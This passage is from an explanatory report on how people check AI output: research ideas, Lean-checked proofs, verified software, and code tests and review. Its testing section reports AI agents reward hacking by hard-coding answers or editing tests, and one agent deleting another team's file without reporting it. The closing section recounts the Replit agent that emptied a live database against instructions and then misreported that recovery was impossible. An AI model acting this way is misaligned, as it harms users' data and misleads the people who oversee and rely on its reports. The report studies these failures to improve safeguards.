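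However, ideas with similar content can differ in quality. Two laptop stands can solve the same problem, one well and one badly. A similarity of 0.41 is therefore not the correlation in the calculation above, which is harmful because it narrows the spread of quality within a batch. GPT-4's ideas were more alike than the students' ideas, but their ratings varied about as much.

The further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had suggested, the less people wanted to buy it, on average. So GPT-4 didn't tend to miss especially good ideas, but the best idea could still be an exception that it missed.

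Much of the lost variety can be recovered. Terwiesch and colleagues tested models released up to early 2025 and measured the variety of each set of ideas as 1 minus the average similarity between them. The students' ideas scored 0.773. GPT-4 Turbo, the most varied single model, scored 0.756, and a mixture of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763, which was statistically indistinguishable from the students' score.

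Prompts also affected the scores. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.679 to 0.757 when the researchers gave it a series of random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. Telling it twice to make each idea bolder lowered the score to 0.575, partly because many of the bolder products involved scents. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, though newer than GPT-4o, scored only 0.495 and repeatedly proposed desk organisers.

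Generating more ideas also helps, but only up to a point. As Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of GPT-4o's ideas from 100 to 1,000, they covered steadily more of the range of the students' ideas, though some student ideas remained very different from all of them. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, but only about 200 per topic were not near-duplicates. The best of 200 independent ideas would be about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in quality, compared with about 3.6 for the best of 4,000.

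Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is. A much-discussed paper argued that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind", and its main example was that their metaphors for time fall into just two clusters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the metaphors and did not find the two clusters. They also object that the original paper compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, because any two answers to one question will have something in common, whoever writes them. They still found some excess similarity under a stricter comparison, though better prompting reliably reduced it, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

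Studies of AI research agents in 2026 suggest that the problem persists. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared agents' ideas with human papers that built on the same earlier work. The agents' ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords at the frontier of their fields the following year, while the human papers covered 36.5%. This measure may favour people, because the frontier consists of what researchers chose to publish, so a good idea that nobody pursued would not count. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) found that 78.4% of the ideas from leading systems recombined elements of the papers they had been given. Plenty of good human research does that too. Both studies compared AI ideas with human research, but neither tested whether the ideas work.

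### Whether people can pick the good ones

Terwiesch and colleagues did not study selection, but they note that a great idea is worthless if someone picks a mediocre one instead. The best evidence on selection comes from Si and colleagues, who had experts rate research ideas and then had other experts carry some of them out.

For the 2024 study, 49 researchers each wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, and a language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style. Then 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing which ones the AI had written. On a ten-point scale for novelty, the AI's ideas averaged 5.64 and the human ideas 4.84. The comparison may overstate the AI's advantage, because most of the human writers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the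 top 43% of their own past ideas.

The reviewers barely agreed with one another. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and checked whether both put the same ideas near the top or the bottom. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at ICLR, a leading AI conference, agreed 71.9% of the time. AI judges did no better, matching the human reviewers between 43.3% and 53.3% of the time.

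For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one of the ideas. Of these, 24 came from the AI and 19 from people. Each researcher ran the experiments, which took 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper on the results. Reviewers, 58 in total, scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
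|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Novelty** | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| **Excitement** | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| **Effectiveness** | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| **Overall** | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The AI ideas ended up scoring slightly lower, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. "This is pretty hard to predict", one of them wrote about an AI idea. Once there were results, reviewers noticed weak experiments, missing comparisons and methods that didn't beat simpler ones.

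The first scores predicted the later ones poorly, which matters more to anyone picking from a list. The correlation between an idea's overall score as a proposal and its score once carried out was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. Across all four measures, no correlation was higher than 0.21, so the 0.3 used in the calculation above may be too high. The samples are too small to rule out 0.3, though, and the later scores are an imperfect measure of quality. Current models may well have better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, but that would not make it easier for a reviewer to foresee how an experiment will turn out.

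Companies have similar trouble when they screen product ideas. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues argue in *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) that AI makes this worse by flooding reviewers with proposals and making weak ones look good through fluent writing. The evidence on fluency is mixed. When Terwiesch and colleagues had an AI rewrite the students' product ideas in GPT-4's style, average purchase intent rose by less than one percentage point, an increase that could be due to chance. Those students had been trained in pitching, so rewriting might help more with ideas from people without that training.

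AI can help screen ideas, but how it presents its advice matters. De Freitas and colleagues describe a field experiment in which an AI advised reviewers whether to pass or reject submissions. Reviewers made better decisions with bare recommendations than they did alone. When the AI also gave written reasons, reviewers followed its recommendations more often, but their decisions were no better than when they worked alone. They looked less closely at the submissions, especially the borderline ones, and became particularly willing to reject. The firm is unlikely to discover that a rejected idea was good, because a rejected idea produces no results to check.

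### Where the tolerance ends

Factual claims in an idea need checking even if the idea is only a suggestion. If an AI proposes a product name and adds that no competitor uses it, the firm loses nothing by discarding a dull name. But if the firm prints 50,000 boxes without searching the trademark register, it is relying on the AI's claim. One of the AI ideas in the 2025 study called for experiments on a dataset that did not exist. The researcher assigned to the project noticed and dropped it. Someone who had already budgeted for the project based on the proposal would have found out too late.

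Poor judgement in picking ideas also matters more when the ideas are hard to test, because easy tests can make up for it. Suppose a picker whose judgement correlates 0.3 with quality shortlists ten of 100 independent ideas, and a reliable test then identifies the best of the ten. The chosen idea lies about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.75 if the picker chooses alone. Testing ten advertising slogans might take an afternoon of showing them to customers, but testing ten research ideas like those in the 2025 study would take more than 1,000 hours of expert work. At the study's rates of $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus per idea, that would cost about $27,000, most of it spent on ideas that the team then abandons.

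A third difficulty is that people who consult the same model separately can get the same idea without knowing it. Each of the nine inventors of the Build-a-Breeze Castle had a good idea but couldn't know about the other eight. Terwiesch and colleagues reproduced this situation by starting a new GPT-4o session for every idea, much as 100 separate users would. Variety fell to 0.452, the lowest score of any method they tried, compared with 0.679 when the model wrote long lists of ideas with its earlier suggestions in context.

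Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI while readers get a narrower range of stories. An organisation that collects ideas from its own staff can counter this by asking people to write down their ideas before they open a chatbot, or by having them choose the problem and leave only the solutions to the AI. When Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o problems that students had identified, its variety score rose to 0.739. Competing firms that all consult the same chatbot have no one to coordinate them, and may not discover how similar their ideas were until the products are on sale.

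## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

A mathematician who asks an AI for a proof needs only one good answer, as does a firm that asks for product names. A computer program can tell a valid proof from an invalid one almost perfectly, whereas experts struggle to tell a good research idea from a bad one. Mathematics therefore shows how far people can rely on a usually wrong AI when they can check its work almost flawlessly.

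### How a proof checker works

A *proof checker* is a program that reads a proof in a precise computer language and tests every step. It relies on a definition from the mathematician David Hilbert, which Nesterov (2026) restates in *Can AI truly prove anything?* A proof is a sequence of statements, each of which either is an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier statements. Checking such a sequence is mechanical, even if finding it took years.

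The most popular checker among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Checking that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, takes four steps:

1. The author writes the statement in Lean's language: if a and b are even, then a + b is even.
2. The author writes the proof: a = 2m and b = 2n, so a + b = 2(m + n).
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, including small ones that people usually skip.
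4. The *kernel*, a small program at Lean's core, compares each step with the rules of logic. It accepts the theorem only if every step passes.

If the author writes 2(m − n) by mistake, the last equation no longer follows and Lean rejects the proof. Fluent writing makes wrong AI answers hard for people to spot, but it has no effect on the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs.

A check this strict makes even a very unreliable AI useful. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 proofs and 990 of them are wrong. A human reviewer who accepts the ten good proofs and catches 95% of the bad ones also accepts about 50 bad ones, so about five in six accepted proofs are wrong. A checker that catches every bad proof accepts only the ten good ones. In the cost formula, the remaining error rate p(1 − d) is zero when the catch rate d is 100%, however large p is. A higher error rate then only increases the number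 of attempts needed, which is 100 per accepted proof in this example.

Until recently, translating a proof into the checker's language was the most laborious part. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Mathematicians with an ordinary subscription to a leading AI model can now have their own papers translated, as Taylor (2026) describes in *Lean for the working mathematician*. The AI translator doesn't need to be reliable either, because Lean rejects a faulty proof whether the mistake was in the original or the translation.

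The catch rate is not quite 100%, because checkers are programs and can have bugs. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses this danger in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog. Lean has already had a bug that could let a false theorem through, and an AI trained to get proofs accepted might exploit another. An author can also add their own axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof, as the Ethereum Foundation points out in a review of one company's Lean code. A careful user therefore checks which axioms a proof uses and, if the result is important, runs the proof through other checkers as well.

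### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 with failures included, so OpenAI could afford for the model to fail on about nine problems out of ten.

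OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to Buzzard. OpenAI had warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the release.

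Lean would have caught a sign error that breaks an argument. Still, the withdrawals alone are weak evidence that the checked manuscripts are better. All three came from one mistake, and 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a mistake placed at random would probably have fallen in one of those anyway. A better reason to trust a checked proof is that Lean's kernel has tested every step.

The withdrawals also show how an unchecked error can spread. Leech and colleagues describe another manuscript in the release, on whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers had an independent 5% chance of a fatal error, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one of them had such an error, which would undermine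 the final result.

### What the checker leaves to people

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement written in the code, which may not be the statement the author meant. Buzzard gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean allows a, b and c to be zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

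A mistake that makes the formal statement false would do little harm, since Lean would reject any attempted proof of it. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If the Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem covered only n = 4, a case that Fermat could prove, Lean would accept a correct proof of it, and a careless reader might believe that the computer had checked the whole theorem.

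Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release and finds that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" might well assume it did. In November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet systematically tested the release for such problems, although he had no reason to expect it to fail.

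Checking the statement can be quick. One of OpenAI's manuscripts proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a certain region. The proof is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is nine lines and uses a definition from mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts have checked.

Other statements are far longer. The AI company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove.

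Someone also has to run the checker. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He could confirm that Lean accepted the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Even a correct proof of the right statement may not be new. The mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 were already in earlier papers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). A proof checker would not have detected this, because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

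A proof can also pass the check without anybody understanding it. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, is 17.4 million lines of Lean long. By the end of November 2026, it had passed six checkers, but no human had read it. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet explain why. Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them, but it would not reveal that the hypothesis had been stated incorrectly in Lean, because all six would check the same statement.

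People must also judge whether a result matters, and they disagree. Leech and colleagues call the result on the zeta function's zeros unprecedented if true, but say it has no practical use. The Association for Human Mathematics complained in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Some enthusiasts want AI to translate all of mathematics into Lean. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by leading Lean users, supports the idea but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

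### More papers than people can review

A proof checker can do only part of a reviewer's job, because conferences choose papers for their importance as well as their correctness. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because of AI. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that people can now use AI to write papers that solve important open problems, even if they don't understand the problem or the field.

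The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions. The STOC committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules, and the public list shows 1,665. Even if only one of the 99 committee members read each paper, each member would have about 17 to read. Submissions are rising at other conferences too, and those to ICLR, the AI conference, tripled in a year to 60,000.

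Authors can now produce a weak paper with little effort, but reviewers still have to spend time on it. STOC's new rules shift some of the burden back to authors. Each author may appear on at most five submissions, and the conference posts submissions publicly under the authors' names. An author must also record a video explaining the work, usually 20 to 30 minutes long. AI may help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk. Under the STOC video instructions, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

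The video tests whether the author understands the paper, which a proof checker can't do. But watching all 1,665 videos would take at least 555 hours, and the rules don't require reviewers to watch any. The committee calls the new rules experiments. Submissions doubled despite the rules, though there might have been more without the limit of five.

### Proofs about software

People can also prove theorems about a computer program, because its instructions have precise meanings. Ordinary tests try a program on some inputs, while a proof can cover every input up to a given size. Such proofs used to require too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

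In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, describes proofs about compiled code, the instructions that a chip runs. These proofs still hold if the compiler, the program that produces those instructions, has a bug.

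The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on generated inputs to see whether it crashes, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, explains the method. Software turned the existing OSS-Fuzz tests into formal statements. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could crash the test program, and a proof checker called Rocq verified the proofs. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed. One bug, in the XML-reading library libexpat, meant that certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its allotted memory.

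The proofs cover only test programs that do one thing at a time, and only the parts of a library that those programs use. They also rule out only certain failures, mainly memory errors, so a library that adds up an invoice wrongly without crashing could still pass. Someone has to define the correct results before a proof can rule out wrong ones. Claude proved a result of this kind for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, by showing that it follows the published standard.

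Claude's proofs also cover only code for RISC-V chips. Most desktop computers and servers use other designs, for which a compiler produces different instructions. A week later, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a machine-checked proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, a much more widely used design. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 is considerably harder to describe mathematically than RISC-V.

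Many programmers use a quicker method: they ask an AI to write a simplified model of their program in Lean, then prove theorems about the model. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, got 16 sets of proposed bug fixes this way with a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't show that the program is correct, because the model may differ from the real code.

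Errors outside the proof can still reach users. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a bug in libcrux, a formally verified library for encryption and digital signatures. The bug was in an internal component that the library depended on, and it gave users corrupted results. A week after that criticism, Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen, which develops libcrux, wrote about the importance of precise guarantees in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). Cryspen had begun rewriting its documentation to clarify what its proofs cover and assume.

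## Software checked by tests and reviewers

Most software has no machine-checked proof of correctness. Programmers instead rely on several checks that take less work, each of which can catch errors the others miss. People write faulty code too, so these checks existed before AI, and companies could apply them to AI-written code from the start.

A programmer or an AI agent usually works on a *branch*, a separate copy of the code where mistakes don't affect customers. When the change is ready, its author opens a *pull request* to ask the *maintainers*, the people responsible for the code, to merge it into the main version. If someone finds an error before the merge, it requires only a repair, r. Once the new version is in use, the same error can cause a loss, L, which may be far larger.

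### What each layer catches

Suppose an online shop asks an AI to write code that takes 10% off every order of $100 or more. For each kind of check, the table lists one error it would probably catch and one it would probably miss.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Compiler**, which translates the code into instructions for the computer | A misspelled variable name | A discount of 1% instead of 10% |
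| **Automated tests**, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers | A $150 order that comes to $148.50 instead of $135 | A missing discount on an order of exactly $100, if no test includes one |
| **Human review** of the pull request | A discount that also applies to gift cards, which the shop never wanted | A clash with code that the reviewer did not open |
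| **Staged release**, which gives the new version to a few customers first | A crash on a type of phone that nobody tested | A slightly wrong price that no customer reports |

Some languages, including Python, check much less before a program runs, so even a misspelled name can get past these checks. A staged release is poor at catching rare faults. If a fault affects one order in 10,000 and the first stage handles 1,000 orders, there is about a 90% chance that it affects none of them.

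The last layer is *rollback*, which means returning to the previous version. Rollback lowers L by shortening the time that an error does harm, but it doesn't find errors. It also doesn't undo what the faulty version has already done, so the shop still has to refund customers who paid too much.

When the same AI writes both the code and the tests, the layers are less independent than they look. If it misreads a discount on orders of "$100 or more" as "more than $100", it may put the same mistake in the test, and the code will pass. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to run the AI's new tests on the old code, where they should fail. A test that passes on the old code can't show that the change works. This check catches such tests but not a shared misreading, because a test of the discount on a $101 order would fail on the old code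 and pass on the new code despite the mistake.

### Code that passes its tests and is still unacceptable

Automated tests pass many code changes that a project's maintainers would not merge. METR (March 2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests. The changes were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade models' fixes to real problems in open-source software. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

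That estimate already allows for inconsistent reviewing. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides a model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes are accepted 34% of the time scores 50%. Reviewers who reject about a third of the changes that a project once accepted will also reject some good work from an AI.

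The maintainers' objections varied in seriousness. Some changes did not fix the problem, and some fixed it but broke something else. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A customer would never notice wordiness or ignored conventions, but they make the code harder for the maintainers to change later.

The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and each had a single attempt with no feedback. Human contributors normally revise their work after a review, and an AI can do the same. If each attempt has an even chance of acceptance and a review takes 20 minutes, a merged change needs 40 minutes of review on average. That may be worthwhile for a change that would take a person a day to write, but not for one that would take half an hour.

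Newer models still fall short on a stricter test, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and specified what a change would need before they would merge it. A change that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Changes that meet all the essential requirements also earn points for quality.

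When the benchmark came out in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%, while Kimi K3 scored 17.7%. A change that a maintainer would merge can still lose points for style, so these scores are not merge rates. At least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's changes must have met every essential requirement, since no change can score above 100%. If those changes earned 80% of the available points on average, about 57% of its changes met every essential requirement.

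One of the original FrontierCode tasks shows why a maintainer might refuse code that works. The maintainer of a C++ project wanted every warning to go through one new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program's output was exactly right, so an ordinary test of the output would pass the change. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings would reach the file. Lu and colleagues count this as a reason to reject the change.

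The October version puts more weight on work that the instructions imply but don't spell out. For example, a request might mention a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in another, and a thorough programmer would fix both. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points on the previous version of the benchmark, where they scored 54.6% and 44.2%, to about 28 points on the October version. A firm that compares models on clearly specified tasks may therefore underestimate how much they will differ on vague requests, which are common in offices.

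Tests can also reject good code, for example by requiring the exact wording of an error message. This seems to be the less common problem on SWE-bench Verified. When METR had maintainers review a small sample of changes that had failed the tests, they found valid changes for only one of 27 issues.

Merged human code is also an imperfect standard. Cognition started from solutions that the projects had already merged, but it often found subtle faults in them during audits, and the final reference solution differs from the merged one in 80% of tasks. In one case, an AI agent auditing the tasks found a security hole in the project's own code.

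### Passing a test without doing the task

A model can also pass a test by cheating. If a test checks that a $150 order comes to $135, the model can write code that returns 135 for an input of 150 and does nothing useful for any other order. It can also edit or delete the test. This behaviour is called *reward hacking*, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

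The rate at which tests catch honest mistakes doesn't apply to cheating, because a successful cheat always passes the tests. A firm that finds its tests catch 90% of honest mistakes still doesn't know how many cheats they let through.

How often agents cheat varies widely by model. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 toq measure the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the rest of the range: 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

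Gray Swan counts other failures besides tampering with tests. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The agent's work would have passed a check of free space alone.

The rates are rough estimates. Opus 5.5's true rate on these scenarios could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%, and a firm's own tasks may offer more or fewer shortcuts than Gray Swan's. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. Still, the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is larger than any plausible margin of error, so the choice of model matters a great deal to anyone who relies on tests.

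Counting cheats is difficult because a well-hidden cheat looks like a correct solution. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a language model to search its evaluation records for cheating, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the model can miss cases. The US standards agency NIST also searched past evaluations and had people confirm each cheat, but warns that its tool may have overlooked others. One kind of cheating it looked for, which occurred on SWE-bench Verified, was solving a task with information the agent was not supposed to have. Efroni plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program, rather than a judge, can detect when an agent takes one.

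Agents' behaviour also depends on what they read about the checks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models, with more than 20,000 agents. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before any of them could see a teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate cheat and have the work accepted, 94% cheated.

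Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. A team that runs several agents on one project should therefore remove rejected cheats from the shared record so that other agents don't find them.

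The shop could make cheating harder by keeping some tests where the agent can't read or change them. Code that returns 135 for every $150 order will fail a hidden test with a $220 order. Hidden tests still check only the cases that somebody thought of, and they would not have saved the other team's file.

### What checking costs developers

Reading and correcting AI code takes time, and developers are poor judges of how much. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run by METR, in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in large projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

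The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, which adds about 23 minutes to a two-hour job. This figure includes any corrections after another developer's review, so it measures the time needed to reach an acceptable result. The developers had predicted that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had shortened them by 20%.

Checking caused only part of the slowdown. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers in the study knew their projects unusually well, which keeps m, the effort of doing a task by hand, low and makes AI harder to justify. Someone new to a project might have saved time with the same tools.

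These tools are now old, and METR tried to update the result with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and eventually covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (February 2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for developers who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no speedup.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. One developer avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger than its estimates.

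Developers' own estimates of how AI affects their speed can't replace timing them. Those in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower. METR (May 2026) has also surveyed AI users about how much faster they work, and warns that people have difficulty answering such quantitative questions accurately.

In 2022, Mozannar and colleagues watched 21 programmers use GitHub Copilot, which then mostly suggested the next few lines of code, and had them label recordings of their own sessions. The programmers spent 22.4% of their time thinking about and verifying suggestions, according to *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Irger and colleagues, 2026). Today's agents write whole features, so the figure may no longer hold, but it shows that v was substantial even when each output was only a few lines long.

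Mozannar's group also found that programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion and put off thinking about it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) reports that they verified the code immediately afterwards in 53.2% of these cases. They may have returned to some of the rest later, so the figure doesn't show how much AI code enters a project unread, which is much harder to observe.

Experience seems to affect who checks AI-generated code. Fawzy and colleagues, cited by Hugie and colleagues, surveyed 162 people who build software with AI. The respondents were broadly aware that generated code carries risks, but their reported checking habits differed with experience. They may have overstated how much they check, but their answers fit the model from Huang and colleagues, in which workers who are bad at finding errors don't check.

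Someone who can't read code can still check what it produces. Hugie and colleagues observed ten biologists using an AI agent, Claude Science, to analyse images of their own tissue samples. All ten judged the agent's work by inspecting images and drawing on what they knew about the tissue. Eight had trouble following what the agent was doing while it ran, and four opened the data in a separate image viewer because the agent's fixed plots were not enough. After a first attempt failed, one biologist waited 24 minutes for a usable view. A tool that made the right picture easy to open would have reduced v without improving the AI.

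### A second model as reviewer

If people lack the time to read every change, another AI can do a first review. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewer catches errors that the model that wrote the code would miss. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors.

A review by the same Claude model in a fresh session and a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the 150 errors. Two reviews by the Claude model found 42.7%. The extra detection could be worth paying for. If 10% of a firm's changes contain an error that costs $500 more to deal with after release than before, catching another 14% of those errors saves $7 per change, probably far more than the difference in price between two AI reviews.

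But the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using two different models, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work. Also, only a third of the test material was code. The rest was technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song found that the outside reviewers did best on the tutorials, while the Claude model did best on code.

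Even the best pair missed more than four errors in ten, so AI review can reduce a person's work but can't safely replace it where errors are serious. It also creates some work, because many of the reviewers' findings matched no planted error, and a developer has to read each one to check whether it is a false alarm.

Better models may not fix this. Song cites Kim and colleagues, who studied more than 350 language models and found that larger and more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. As models improve, a second model may therefore have fewer errors to catch but be less likely to catch each one.

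### Agents that act on live systems

All these checks depend on a pause between writing a change and using it. If an agent deletes the wrong file on a branch, someone can restore it from the main version in a few minutes. But an agent with access to a live system can do lasting damage with one command before anyone reviews it.

The Replit deletion that Rabanser and colleagues mention is an example. Replit lets people create software by describing it to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an app. He had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission, but it ran commands that emptied the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

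An agent that has just made a serious mistake is a poor source on whether the mistake can be repaired. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly replied that a rollback would not work. According to Lemkin's public posts at the time, Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. The incident caused some lost time and a good deal of alarm, but Lemkin could have lost the whole database by believing the agent.

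Better tests would not have helped, because the fault was not in any code waiting for a merge. The freeze did not help either, since it was only an instruction and nothing enforced it. Several ordinary limits would have contained the damage:

- **A separate database for development.** The agent could then have emptied only a copy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate the two automatically.
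- **Restricted permissions.** An agent whose account can read live records but not delete them can't empty the database, whatever it misunderstands.
- **Approval for destructive commands.** The system holds a deletion until a person confirms it. This works only if such requests are rare enough for people to read them.
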